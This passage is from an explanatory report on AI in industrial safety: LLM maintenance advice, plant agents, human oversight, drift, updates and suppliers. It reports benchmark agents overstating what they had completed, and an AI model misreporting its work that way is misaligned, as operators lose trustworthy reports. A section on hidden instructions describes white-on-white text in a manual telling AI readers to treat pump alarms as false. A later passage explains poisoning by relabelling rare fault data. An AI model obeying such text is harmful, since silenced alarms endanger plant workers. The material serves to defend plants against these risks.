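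The manual is for an earlier version of the machine. This one has an accumulator, a vessel that keeps oil under pressure after the pump stops, and the answer doesn't mention draining it. When the technician loosens the hose, oil sprays out at a pressure that can pierce skin. The door interlock offers no protection because it only stops the mould from closing. Checking a pressure gauge on that part of the circuit would have revealed the danger, whatever the source of the instructions.

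Small error rates add up in long procedures. If each step in a 12-step procedure has a 98% chance of being correct and errors are independent, more than one procedure in five contains a mistake. One firm in the survey by Chambers and colleagues said that GPT-4 wrote its safety documents with over 90% accuracy, but did not explain how it counted errors. The firm's managers review every document, and it does not use the model for high-risk operations.

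*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of maintenance advice. It contains 6,690 multiple-choice questions based on 118 rules written by engineers. Each question describes a piece of equipment and the condition that triggered an alert, and asks which maintenance action fits or does not fit. The best of 29 models scored 73.6%. Nine practitioners averaged 45.0% in a small comparison, so an assistant may well be more accurate about unfamiliar equipment than the person asking.

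However, the models' knowledge was brittle. The leading model scored 13.8 points lower when it had ten possible answers instead of four. When the researchers inverted the condition so that the original answer became wrong, it still chose that answer 63% of the time. It seems to have recognised a familiar alert without working out what the readings meant.

The benchmark provides little evidence about the hose case because more than half its questions concern air-handling units. The questions also cover what to inspect or repair, not how to make the equipment safe first. In three models, accuracy fell by 9% to 10% when the researchers removed the description of the equipment, and an assistant that does not know about the accumulator similarly lacks part of that information.

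Even a correct diagnosis can lead to a dangerous action. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly identifies a loss of cooling in a reactor but recommends a response that relies on a suspect flow reading or comes too late. The framework evaluates the proposed action separately from the diagnosis, and a single failed safety check disqualifies the action. "Verify", "hold" and "escalate" count as valid answers when the evidence is poor. For the hose, the right answer might have been to ask whether the machine had an accumulator. The framework so far covers only two plant profiles, a stirred-tank reactor and a distillation column.

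### Agents that act through plant software

An AI agent is a language model set up to use other software repeatedly. It can query the historian, open a work order or change a setting, and it reads each result before choosing the next step. Unlike a reinforcement-learning controller, it takes its goals in ordinary language.

Suppose operators ask an agent to increase a reactor's output. The agent reads that the cooling valve is 60% open, concludes that there is spare cooling, and raises the feed rate by 5%. It then reads the valve position again to check the effect. But the link to the historian, the database that stores plant readings, has failed, so the historian returns the last stored value, which is still 60%. The agent keeps raising the feed rate. The real valve is soon fully open, and the temperature starts to climb by one degree a minute, reaching the trip point ten minutes later.

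Simple rules outside the model would have prevented this. The software could reject any reading more than 30 seconds old, and the PLC could limit both the feed rate and how fast it can change.

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested language-model agents on 141 maintenance scenarios involving four chillers and two air-handling units. The agents retrieved sensor data, made forecasts and prepared work orders, and another language model graded the results. The best model, GPT-4.1, completed 65% of the tasks, but only 38% when it had to plan all the steps in advance. The models tested are now old, so these scores do not show how well current models perform.

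In one scenario, an agent is asked to forecast a chiller's energy use, although the chiller had been off and its power readings were all zero. The correct response is that the data are insufficient. Across about 881 runs, the researchers counted 122 cases in which an agent overstated what it had completed and 160 in which it recovered badly from an error. An agent that wrongly reports an isolation valve as closed is more dangerous than one that reports that it failed. When the researchers let agents request clarification, one model's completion rate rose from 59% to 66%.

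The benchmark has since grown to 467 scenarios. According to *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026), failures cluster in tasks that require counting across documents, combining sources or following relationships between pieces of equipment, such as which pump cools which reactor. The scenarios mostly concern data and maintenance planning, so a high score would not show that an agent can safely change settings on a running process.

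*From Detection to Action* (2026) proposes a safer design for agents that respond to faults. Fixed software checks each proposed action against the interlocks, the operating limits and a prediction of how the process will respond, and a fallback takes over if no plan passes. These checks avoid the language model's reasoning errors but may rely on the same data. If the prediction also assumes that the valve is 60% open, the extra feed will look safe.

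### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and it cannot always distinguish the two. This allows prompt injection, in which someone adds text to that material to try to direct the model.

A supplier's manual could contain an instruction, in white letters on a white page, for any AI reader to treat low-flow alarms on a certain pump as false. An agent that consults the manual while investigating such an alarm might follow the instruction and close the alarm without anyone checking the pump. The text could equally be in an email or a comment on a work order, so its author needs no access to the control network. The text need not be malicious either. An old note that tells staff to bypass a door switch during installation could mislead an agent that takes it for a current instruction.

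Models may get better at ignoring such text, but a plant can also limit what a misled agent can do. An agent that reads outside documents should not be able to silence alarms or change settings until a person has looked at the original evidence. CISA recommends pushing data out of the OT network so the AI system has no permanent route back in. This helps stop a misled agent from changing a setpoint, but the agent can still give an operator bad advice.

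### The agencies' judgement on safety decisions

In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies wrote in voluntary guidance that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). Their reasons were that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions on its own and that it can give operators plausible but false information. Their judgement therefore applies to AI that advises operators as well as to AI that controls equipment automatically. Other parts of the guidance give further reasons, some of which would still apply to a more capable model.

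| Reason | What it mainly depends on | What a more capable model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or invented answers | Capability | Makes them rarer |
| Different answers to the same question | Predictability | Little; settings can reduce the randomness |
| Answers that arrive too late | Timing | Little; a larger model may be slower |
| Decisions that are hard to trace or audit | Predictability and accountability | May explain itself better, but the explanation can be wrong |
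| Human responsibility for functional safety | Accountability | Nothing |

The judgement is most out of date on **capability**. GPT-5.5 is much better than GPT-4o, and newer models are probably better still. But GPT-5.5 failed three quarters of the hard PLC cases, and even a model that is right 99.9% of the time would fall far short of the target for a robot's protective stop, like the person-detector.

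**Predictability** improves less reliably. Engineers can list every input to a door interlock and check the response. A language model can be set to give the same answer to identical text, but rewording the text may still change the answer. De Silva and colleagues found that rewriting the alert rules as prose, without changing their meaning, lowered models' scores by an average of 4.2 points.

How much a delay matters depends on the hazard. Chambers and colleagues classify language models as systems with delays of seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 4.8 metres in three seconds, so a language model is too slow to trigger a robot's protective stop. The reactor warms by one degree a minute, so there is time for a slow answer.

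The agencies hold that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, and a more capable model does not change that. After an accident, an employer has to show why it trusted the protection, and a model's high average score would be a weak justification.

The judgement is therefore still sound for decisions that a model makes while the plant is running, and better models alone will not change that. But it does not justify a ban on using language models in safety engineering. An engineer could ask a model to look for missing interlocks in a 20-year-old program, compare each suggestion with the process, and use a model checker on the revised code. Once installed, that code runs without the language model, so the model's randomness and delays no longer matter, and the engineer who approved the code is accountable for it. The main remaining danger is that both the engineer and the model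 overlook a hazard, which a more capable model would make less likely.

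## Why operators miss a model's errors

Many plants rely on a person to catch a model's errors. CISA recommends a human in the loop for critical operational technology (OT) decisions, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. But people come to trust a model that is usually right, ignore one that raises too many false alarms, lose the skill to do the model's job themselves, or lack the time or authority to act. In some plants, the person never sees the errors that matter most.

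### What a second inspector can catch

Two checks of the same part catch far more than one if their errors are independent, as in the maintenance example. But Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, warns that people who check the same work are rarely independent, and the same caution applies to a person and a model:

defects missed by both = defects the model misses × share of those that the person also misses

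Operators can miss a much larger share of the defects a model overlooks than they would miss working alone. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment in Berlin in which 42 students searched 320 images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, while others received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot marked 94.8% of them but missed five near the end. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, and students working after the robot found 3.3, so the miss rate rose from 16% to 34%.

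The table applies these rates to the foundry, where a model with 90% recall rejects 900 of the year's 1,000 defective calipers and passes 100.

| Arrangement | Defective calipers shipped | Combined recall |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100 | 90% |
| Inspector sees only the rejected calipers | 244 | 76% |
| Inspector sees every caliper with the model's marks | 34 | 97% |
| Inspector sees every caliper without the marks | 16 | 98% |

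An inspector who sees only rejected calipers cannot catch any of the 100 defective ones that the model missed. If that inspector also misses 16% of the real cracks, they will pass another 144 defective calipers. The last two rows assume that the plant scraps everything the model rejects. Their figures are also optimistic, because the cracks a model misses are often faint ones that people miss too.

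Plants still choose to have operators check only the rejects because it is cheaper. At one minute each, checking the rejects takes about 180 hours a year, while checking a million calipers takes about 16,700 hours, or roughly ten full-time jobs. *Managing human-AI collaborations within Industry 5.0 scenarios via knowledge graphs* describes a compromise on an injection moulding line, where an operator checks the rejected parts and those for which the model's prediction is uncertain.

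The foundry could add the 20,000 accepted calipers with the highest defect scores to the inspector's checks. If scores follow bell curves, as assumed earlier, these would include about 58 of the 100 defective calipers the model missed, and the inspector would find about 49 of those 58 in some 330 extra hours of work. The 42 defective calipers outside this group would still leave the plant uninspected because the model gave them low scores.

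### Reliance on a model that is usually right

The students who worked after the robot uncovered almost all of each board, took their time and rated their effort as high, but Cymek and colleagues suspect that they paid less attention to what they were looking at. If so, a supervisor who checks only how long inspectors spend on each part would miss the problem. The experiment had only five critical defects and no experienced inspectors, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

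Studies in medicine suggest the same. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study in which ten readers examined 60 cases without AI, then again with it six weeks later. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, and eye-tracking showed that they looked at those cases slightly less closely. Nearly half of the AI's suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would accept, and only 14 cases involved missed cancers. In a study from Milan, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases.

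In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 participants checked values that an AI had extracted from company emissions reports. Their attitude to AI predicted their performance better than any demographic factor, and sceptics caught more errors than people who favoured automation. The researchers measured attitudes but did not try to change them, so the result does not show that making a plant's inspectors more sceptical would improve their performance.

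The model's errors are also rare, and Cymek points out that people often miss targets they seldom see. At the foundry, only about one accepted caliper in 9,900 is defective. An inspector who spent ten seconds on each would work for an average of 27 hours between one cracked caliper and the next.

### Siemens workers with and without heatmaps

The best factory evidence comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In 2021, 48 workers at a Siemens plant in Switzerland each inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defects, with about ten seconds per image. The workers had an average of almost 14 years' experience. The researchers randomly assigned them to see either the AI's quality score alone or the same score with a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking where the AI detected possible defects.

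| Measure | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective boards rejected and the share of good boards approved. Heatmaps raised it by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and did not slow the workers down.

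Experienced workers who saw only the AI's score found fewer defects than the AI would have found alone, because they approved four or five of the 26 defective boards it had correctly flagged. Blind trust does not explain this, since they also corrected most of the AI's errors. The AI's results imply that it missed two defective boards and flagged three good ones, and the score-only workers corrected more than four of these five errors on average. With the heatmap, workers approved only about two of the correctly flagged boards. At the foundry, an inspector who dismissed correct warnings as often as the score-only workers did would release more than 150 defective calipers, more than the model misses.

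The experiment shows that heatmaps are better than bare scores, but it had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show that either is better than unaided inspection. The figures for overruled errors are based on five images. One board in seven was defective, so the workers had good reason to stay alert. The published version by Senoner and colleagues also lists EthonAI, a Zurich company that sells AI software to manufacturers, as the current address of some of its authors.

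Explanations can also mislead. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists, heatmaps again raised balanced accuracy, but radiologists who saw them overruled only 50.8% of the AI's errors, compared with 57.7% for those who did not. A highlighted area may make a wrong suggestion more convincing. *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* (Apak, 2026) reports that explanations made trust steadier among operators of an automotive press line, but only three operators took part and the paper gives no scores.

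### Fatigue from false alarms

False alarms teach people to ignore the model. Suppose a maintenance model scores 200 pumps every day and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy ones, raising about 730 false alarms a year. If ten pumps develop real faults and the model detects nine, only about one alarm in 80 is real. A planner who has time to check half the alarms, and cannot tell which are real, will on average find 4.5 of the ten faults, which reduces the effective recall from 90% to 45%.

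CISA advises operators to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true positives. It also warns that alarm errors distract staff and can lead to further mistakes, but gives no measurements.

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested alarm load in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, were divided into four groups with increasing levels of support. In the hardest of three scenarios, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes.

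In the flood, the group whose system prioritised alarms made significantly fewer errors than the group whose system differed only in lacking this feature (p = 0.034). This is modest evidence, since the researchers made 31 comparisons between those two groups and one or two would reach that level by chance. Adding AI that diagnosed the fault and recommended steps sped up reaction and recovery in the two simpler scenarios. In the flood, it made no significant difference to errors (p = 0.176), though with about 21 people in each group the test could have missed a moderate benefit.

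An 18-minute test shows the effect of too many alarms at once, but it is too short to show how months of false alarms affect an operator's willingness to respond.

### Loss of manual skill

Operators learn a process by running it. At the butadiene column in Yokkaichi, operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes, or about 35,000 times a year if the column runs all year. Each time, they could see how the process responded. The learned controller now makes these adjustments. Operators can still switch it off, but that protects the plant only if they can control the column by hand, and anyone hired since 2022 may have had little practice.

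Inspectors who see only the parts the model rejects can lose skill, because they get no practice at finding faint cracks on parts that look good. The plant may later ask the same inspectors to label photographs for the next version of the model. If they miss a crack, that photograph goes into the training data labeled "good".

CISA and Chambers and colleagues both list loss of skill as a risk, but neither measured it. The mechanism is plausible, but the size of the effect in factories is uncertain. A plant could measure it by testing its operators on the same simulated fault before installing a model and again a year later.

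### Too little time or authority

Oversight can prevent an accident only if

time from the first visible sign to harm > time to notice + time to check + time to act

No one can meet this condition for a robot that must stop within a second. If cooling fails in the example reactor, the operator has ten minutes before the trip when the setpoint is 170°C and seven when it is 173°C. An operator who needs eight minutes (three to notice the temperature rise, three to check it and two to restore cooling) would be in time at 170°C but too late at 173°C. CISA advises caution with AI that acts directly on a process, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

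Operators also have limited time to inspect parts. The researchers excluded six of the 56 workers who began the Siemens experiment because they did not finish within the 35 minutes allowed, so the results describe only workers who could keep up. On a real line, a slower worker has to rush or let parts through unchecked.

An operator who notices an error in time may still hesitate to stop the line. The lost production is immediate and attributed to the operator, while the harm from not stopping is uncertain and may occur months later in a customer's car. If one suspicion in five is correct, stopping for all five may be justified for a brake part, but a supervisor will see four unnecessary stops. The Siemens workers could reject any image without disrupting production, so their results do not show how they would behave under this pressure.

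### When assistance improves detection

People can still do better with AI than without it. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) reports that AI support improved detection and helped radiologists focus more on suspicious areas. In the radiologists' version of the heatmap experiment, participants also made up for many of the AI's misses. The AI alone found 71.4% of the images with lung lesions, while radiologists using it found 90.4%, with or without heatmaps.

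The strongest evidence comes from a large Swedish screening trial published in The Lancet in 2026. Radiologists discussing it in Diagnostic Imaging (2026) note that AI-supported screening found more cancers than standard reading by two radiologists, with comparable specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared). The trial took place in real screening, where cancers are rare, so it is more relevant to a factory than a test in which one item in seven is defective. However, radiologists have years of specialist training and are not usually limited to ten seconds per image.

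A second inspection helps less when the second inspector relies on the first, but it can still be worthwhile. Cymek ran two laboratory experiments in which pairs of people inspected images for rare targets. Second inspectors who could see the first person's marks spent less time searching, but the pairs still found more targets than one person working alone.

### Conditions for effective oversight

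A person can correct a model only with information independent of the model. If a soft sensor relies on a flow meter that sticks, an operator who checks the estimate against the same meter will miss the error. A laboratory sample or a separate thermometer could reveal it. For independent checks, CISA suggests vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and the operator's own senses.

For inspectors, independence means judging the part before seeing the model's answer. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of face matching, cites preliminary evidence that this reduces over-reliance. In Cymek's other experiment, the second person could not see the first one's marks, and neither showed signs of making less effort. Together, the pairs spent more time and found more targets than people working alone, but they also raised more false alarms.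 A plant that cannot check every part independently can limit these checks to the accepted parts with the highest defect scores.

The plant also has to give staff enough time to notice an error, check it and act, based on how long its own staff take. If they take longer than the hazard allows, the plant needs automatic protection instead of a supervisor. Where inspectors cannot keep up, the plant can slow the line or add people.

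Operators need scheduled **practice without the model**. One eight-hour shift at Yokkaichi under manual control would give an operator about 32 rounds of valve adjustments. Plants should run such shifts at setpoints that are safe for manual control, and operators should practise rare faults and alarm floods on a simulator.

Seeded test faults show whether the inspector is still looking. Airport security systems insert fake threats into baggage scans for a similar reason. Each day, the foundry could add ten photographs of cracked calipers to the inspector's screen. The model must miss these cracks, because if it marks them, the test measures only whether the inspector follows its marks. After a month, 300 test images would show the inspector's detection rate to within about four percentage points, enough to tell 84% from 66%. Photographs are safer than real parts, since a cracked test caliper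 that nobody finds could be shipped.

Finally, operators need authority to stop the line or return to conventional control without asking first, and managers must not penalise a reasonable stop that proves unnecessary. Records can show whether this works in practice. The medical review *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the person's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision. In a factory, such records would show how often inspectors changed a correct decision to match the model's result, which a count of overrides alone would not show.

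## Plant changes, model updates and suppliers

A model that was accurate last month can become dangerous without any fault in its code, because the plant has changed or someone has installed a newer version.

### The forging machine and the new steel

In the forging example from Brintrup and colleagues, a learned model estimates the time to a machine's next failure from the number and shape of the parts the machine makes. These estimates become less accurate when metal from a new supplier puts higher loads on the machine.

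The model never had the material as an input, which didn't matter while every delivery was alike. Suppose a bearing in the machine's drive lasts 40 weeks and the model schedules its replacement for week 35. A rolling bearing's life falls roughly with the cube of its load. If the new steel raises the load by 10%, the bearing lasts 40/1.1³, or about 30 weeks. The model still schedules the replacement for week 35, five weeks after the bearing fails. Technicians may then have to free a hot workpiece from a jammed machine.

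Brintrup and colleagues do not say who in the plant knew what. In a typical plant, the information might be divided as follows.

| Department | What its staff could see | What they would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | A new supplier whose steel meets the specification | That a model depends on the old steel |
| Quality laboratory | Slightly stronger steel, within the permitted range | What the extra strength does to the machine |
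| Production | A machine working harder but making good parts | That this matters to anyone else |
| Maintenance | Failures that come earlier than forecast | That the steel has changed |
| The model's owner | The usual part counts and shapes | Any of the above |

Many plants have a procedure called management of change, in which they review the safety effects of a change before making it. An ordinary purchase may not trigger this review. The US standard on process safety management, for example, exempts replacements that satisfy the design specification. The forge's engineers wrote their steel specification to get good parts, so steel can meet it and still invalidate the model. The model's owner could list the conditions under which the model was trained, such as the steel grade, supplier and lubricant. The purchasing software could then require the owner's approval before anyone changes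 one of them.

*Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (Gao, Perathoner and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 1,200 batches of a chemical made over five years by the chemicals company Merck. During that time, a raw-material vendor moved production to another site. The material was supposed to be equivalent, but its measured properties before and after the move formed two clusters with hardly any overlap. Without retraining, the model that predicted product quality made many errors larger than the whole range within which Merck tries to keep the product.

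### Changes in inputs and changes in outcomes

In input drift, the mix of inputs changes, but the same inputs still lead to the same outcomes. This would happen if the forge took an order for larger parts. In concept drift, the same inputs lead to different outcomes. After the change of steel, the forge makes the same number of parts in the same shapes, but the machine wears out faster.

The kind of drift depends partly on what the plant measures. Merck's model used measurements of the raw material, so the vendor's move showed up in its inputs. If the forge's model had used the steel's strength as an input, the new steel would have shown up in its inputs too. The forge's model would still have needed data on how stronger steel affects wear, but its owner would have had a warning.

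Real plants often have both kinds at once. In *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026), Choi, Lee and colleagues worked with Samsung engineers to study chip-making data in which both the sensor readings and the measured results shifted towards higher values over several months. They attribute such shifts to ageing equipment, process adjustments, maintenance and sensor calibration, all routine in a factory.

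Input drift does not always make a model much worse. In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, artificial noise, blur and shadows lowered the average AUROC of three inspection methods from about 91% to between 49% and 74%. Real changes in lighting, background and camera angle, tested on a different set of photographs, lowered it by only 2 to 4 points. An alarm about changed inputs is therefore a reason to check the model, not proof that it has failed.

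### A drift test and its blind spot

A common test for input drift is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares recent data with data from a reference period. For every value x, it takes the share of readings at or below x in each period and finds the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

*End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (Bayram, Ahmed and Hallin, 2025) uses this statistic at the Swedish steelmaker Uddeholm to score how well new data match the reference. Suppose an engineer at the forge compares the number of parts made per shift.

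| Parts per shift | Reference shifts at or below | Recent shifts at or below | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 450 | 50% | 20% | 0.30 |
| 500 | 80% | 45% | 0.35 |
| 550 | 95% | 80% | 0.15 |

Here D is 0.35. With n readings in each period, chance produces a gap above 1.36 × √(2/n) about 5% of the time. For 100 shifts that limit is 0.19, so the engineer can conclude that production has changed. For 20 shifts it is 0.43, so the same gap could be due to chance. For 100,000 sensor readings it is 0.006, so even trivial changes exceed it. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a study of supply-chain models in which every such test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice.

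The test cannot detect the new steel, because part counts and shapes are the same as before and D stays within its normal range. Solozobov demonstrated the same problem with 1.37 million loan records. When he changed only the relation between the borrowers' data and the outcomes, all four of his monitors showed exactly zero change. A more sensitive test would not have helped, because the monitored data had not changed.

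Plants can also monitor a model's outputs. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) recommends investigating any sudden change in the share of carpet that the model flags, since new yarn lots and dye batches change what normal carpet looks like. This would not work at the forge either, because the same inputs produce the same estimates.

### Waiting for outcomes

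A plant can detect concept drift by comparing predictions with actual results. How long this takes depends on the process. At Uddeholm, the model uses the first two minutes of a vacuum-pumping cycle to predict the cycle's lowest pressure. A cycle lasts at most 20 minutes, so staff soon know whether the prediction was right. Merck makes three or four batches a week and tests each one.

Machine failures are much rarer. Suppose a plant has ten serious faults a year and its model's recall falls from 90% to 70%. The expected number of missed faults rises from one a year to three. But a model with 90% recall would still miss three or more in about 7% of years, so three misses are weak evidence of a problem. Four or more would be convincing, since a model with 90% recall would miss that many in only about 1% of years. With recall at 70%, the plant has a 35% chance of seeing four or more misses in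 the first year. It will probably run a much worse model for over a year without convincing evidence of the decline, and it can gather that evidence only through breakdowns.

The forge could find out sooner by measuring an effect of the steel that appears before the failure. A force sensor on the machine or a record of the motor's current might have shown the higher load during the first shift.

### Retraining as a safety-relevant change

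The usual response to drift is to retrain the model on newer data. At Merck, retraining every five batches after the vendor's move cut the number of poor predictions by 25% to 30% in the main benchmark. But the schedule mattered. When the drift was gradual, retraining every 100 batches on only the latest 100 sometimes produced up to 40% more predictions in the worse error categories than not retraining at all.

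A retrained model can also learn to treat a fault as normal. *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams* (Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated data to examine a steel rolling mill. When the mill starts a new product, its sensor readings change, and the model should adapt. The readings change in a similar way when a bearing begins to fail, and a model that adapts automatically may stop reporting the failure. Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues want a person to decide which has happened, using charts that show which sensors the model now relies on. In their design, however, the model adapts while the person is still deciding. In a safety-relevant use, the old version should stay in service until the person has decided.

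A model that performs better overall can still be more dangerous. Suppose the forge's supplier offers a new version of a model that detects faults from vibration, and the plant tests the old and new versions on 1,000 recordings of known faults.

| Fault | Recordings | Missed by old version | Missed by new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn bearing | 600 | 60 | 24 |
| Loose die | 300 | 30 | 12 |
| Worn brake | 100 | 5 | 20 |
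| All faults | 1,000 | 95 | 56 |

Overall recall rises from 90.5% to 94.4%, but recall for worn brakes falls from 95% to 80%. A sales brochure would include only the overall figure. The brake stops the moving ram, so a worn one may fail to stop it when someone is reaching in.

Researchers call a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), a study of language models, defines the rate as

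negative flip rate = P(new version wrong | old version right)

For the worn brake it is at least 15 in 95, or about 16%. Average scores hide such losses because gains elsewhere offset them. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) gives an example of two updates with the same net effect on accuracy, where one changes 10% of all cases from right to wrong and the other changes 30%. Negative flips are most likely when developers add new categories, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). A plant that asks its supplier to add a fault type should therefore retest all the old ones.

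### Versions, regression tests, trials and rollback

To compare versions of an AI system or restore an earlier one, a plant must have kept, for each version, the trained model, its training data, the software that prepares the inputs, the rejection threshold and any limits stored in the PLC. Uddeholm's system stores every prediction with the version of the model that made it. After an accident, investigators could use such a record to determine which model was running.

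A regression test checks that a new version still handles cases the old one handled. For safety, the most important cases are the hazardous ones, such as worn brakes, cracked calipers or kneeling workers. The plant should decide before the test how many new misses it will accept for each hazard, and better results on bearings should not offset more misses on brakes. Developers must not train on the test cases, or a pass will mean little. The test set also needs new cases when the plant changes, because recordings made with the old steel may not show how well the model performs with the new steel.

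In a trial run, the new version receives the same live data as the old one, but nobody acts on its outputs. Staff then examine the cases where the two disagree. This is a good way to find missing inputs, slow responses and floods of false alarms, but a poor way to find faults the new version fails to detect, because a short trial may include few serious faults. If a plant has ten a year, a one-month trial has about a 43% chance of containing none. A trial run also can't show how a process would respond to a new controller, because the controller's commands never reach the valves.

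The next step is to let the new version control a small part of the work, such as one press out of eight, and restore the old version if results get worse. Software companies call the limited trial a canary release and the return to the old version a rollback. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested a scheme of this kind on 13 data streams. When retraining took few resources, removing the canary stage improved the overall score on 11 of the 13. The scheme even scored worse than plain retraining on a stream that the researchers had corrupted to show the value of rollback.

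These results are a reason not to expect staged releases to improve average accuracy. They are weaker evidence about safety, because the score counted every wrong prediction equally. A plant that would accept 50 extra false alarms to avoid one missed brake fault would give missed faults more weight, and for that plant a canary release may be worth the delay.

Rolling back to an older version also may not work after a plant changes its materials, a problem software companies rarely face. If a new version fails at the forge, the old version is wrong too, because it is still based on the old steel. CISA advises plants to set thresholds at which they return to a system without AI. The forge could return to a fixed service interval, shortened to allow for the higher load.

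### Dividing responsibility

Several companies are usually involved in one model. CISA tells owners to define and clearly communicate each party's role, partly to avoid confusion about liability after an accident. The following division would be sensible for the forge.

| Party | What it is best placed to determine | What it should provide |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The conditions the training data covered | A list of those conditions, recall for each type of fault, notice of changes |
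| Machine builder | Safe loads and stopping times | Load limits, and protection that works whatever the model's output |
| Integrator, which connects the parts | How the model, PLC and network affect each other | Tests of the whole system, including loss of the model |
| Plant operator, the company that runs the plant | Materials, maintenance and how people use the machine | Reports of changes and failures, and the decision to keep running |

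The steel problem falls between the first and last rows. The developer could have said that the model assumed one kind of steel, but the developer had no way of learning that the steel had changed. The plant knew about the new steel but not about the assumption. The bearing would have failed early even if both had done their jobs well.

Brintrup and colleagues warn that firms may be tempted to buy AI rather than build it to shift responsibility to the seller, and that buying it makes the training data harder to investigate. A contract can settle which company pays for an accident, but the employer keeps its legal duty to its workers.

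### Silent updates and cloud outages

No public report from 2025 or 2026 appears to link a factory injury to a silent update, a cloud outage or corrupted training data, but it is easy to see how each could cause harm.

Suppose a vendor hosts the foundry's inspection model online and installs a better version overnight. The foundry rejects calipers that score above 0.70. The old version scored a typical hairline crack at 0.80. The new version scores it at 0.65 but scores sound calipers far lower than before, so it separates cracked calipers from sound ones more clearly. Because the threshold is still 0.70, the foundry now ships most of its cracked calipers. It also rejects fewer calipers overall, which managers may mistake for the improvement the vendor promised.

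An outage can also go unnoticed. If a monitoring service sends a message only when a pump is failing, staff may assume the pump is fine while the service's servers are down. The service should therefore send a regular signal, and software on site should raise an alarm when the signal stops. If the model sets a process temperature, the PLC also needs a safe setpoint to return to during an outage. CISA notes that some industrial devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to work at all.

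The supplier may also close down. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026), the chief executive of the industrial security company Dragos, expects a market correction in AI and asks what would happen to a plant if its AI application became unavailable overnight. Lee advises operators to get continuity commitments from vendors and to remain able to run without AI.

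### New connections and corrupted data

A model that runs on a vendor's servers needs data from the plant, and a careless connection can let an attacker reach the controllers. Lee reports that one hacking group spent months mapping control loops in US infrastructure, and that another attacked energy systems in Poland in December 2025, including software that manages renewable power. Lee does not say that AI played a part in either case, and Dragos sells the monitoring he recommends. But the cases show that attackers are interested in the kind of equipment that plants are now connecting to AI. One-way transfer of data out of the plant removes the permanent route back in. It also limits the damage from instructions hidden in documents.

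An attacker who cannot reach a controller may still be able to corrupt the data a model learns from, which is called data poisoning. Brintrup and colleagues cite research in which a few wrong labels corrupted a self-learning 3D printer. Poisoning is easier when a fault is rare. If only 40 of 50,000 training recordings show a worn brake, an attacker who relabels 20 of them as healthy changes 0.04% of the data but half the examples of the most dangerous fault. A careless technician or a badly calibrated sensor could cause the same errors. Either way, a regression test on brake recordings stored separately from the training data could reveal the damage before the new version enters service.

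Contracts can cover much of this. CISA lists terms that plants should seek from vendors, but its list leaves some gaps.

| Problem | What CISA advises | What a plant should add |
|---|---|---|
| Silent update | Details of all AI features; a warning if the vendor finds that the AI can give improper advice | Notice before every model change, and the right to delay it |
| Outage or closure | Operation on site or without constant internet access; a way to switch AI features off | A copy of the last approved version that runs without the vendor |
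| New connection | Explicit security duties in cloud contracts; approved routes for remote access | No remote changes while the machine is running |
| Corrupted data | Control over where data are stored and who can change them | Results on the plant's own hazardous cases after each retraining |

A small manufacturer may lack the bargaining power to get such terms, but it can get much of the same protection by choosing a model that runs on its own computer and changes only when its staff install a new version.

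## What a manufacturer's risk assessment needs to contain

Contract terms and regression tests help only if someone has worked out which models could injure people, and how. In Britain, HSE says employers must assess the risks of any use of AI that affects health and safety at work, and that the assessment should cover cyber threats. HSE plans to publish guidance in 2026/27 on how the rules apply to AI. Until then, a plant has to adapt proposals from elsewhere.

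### What existing proposals cover

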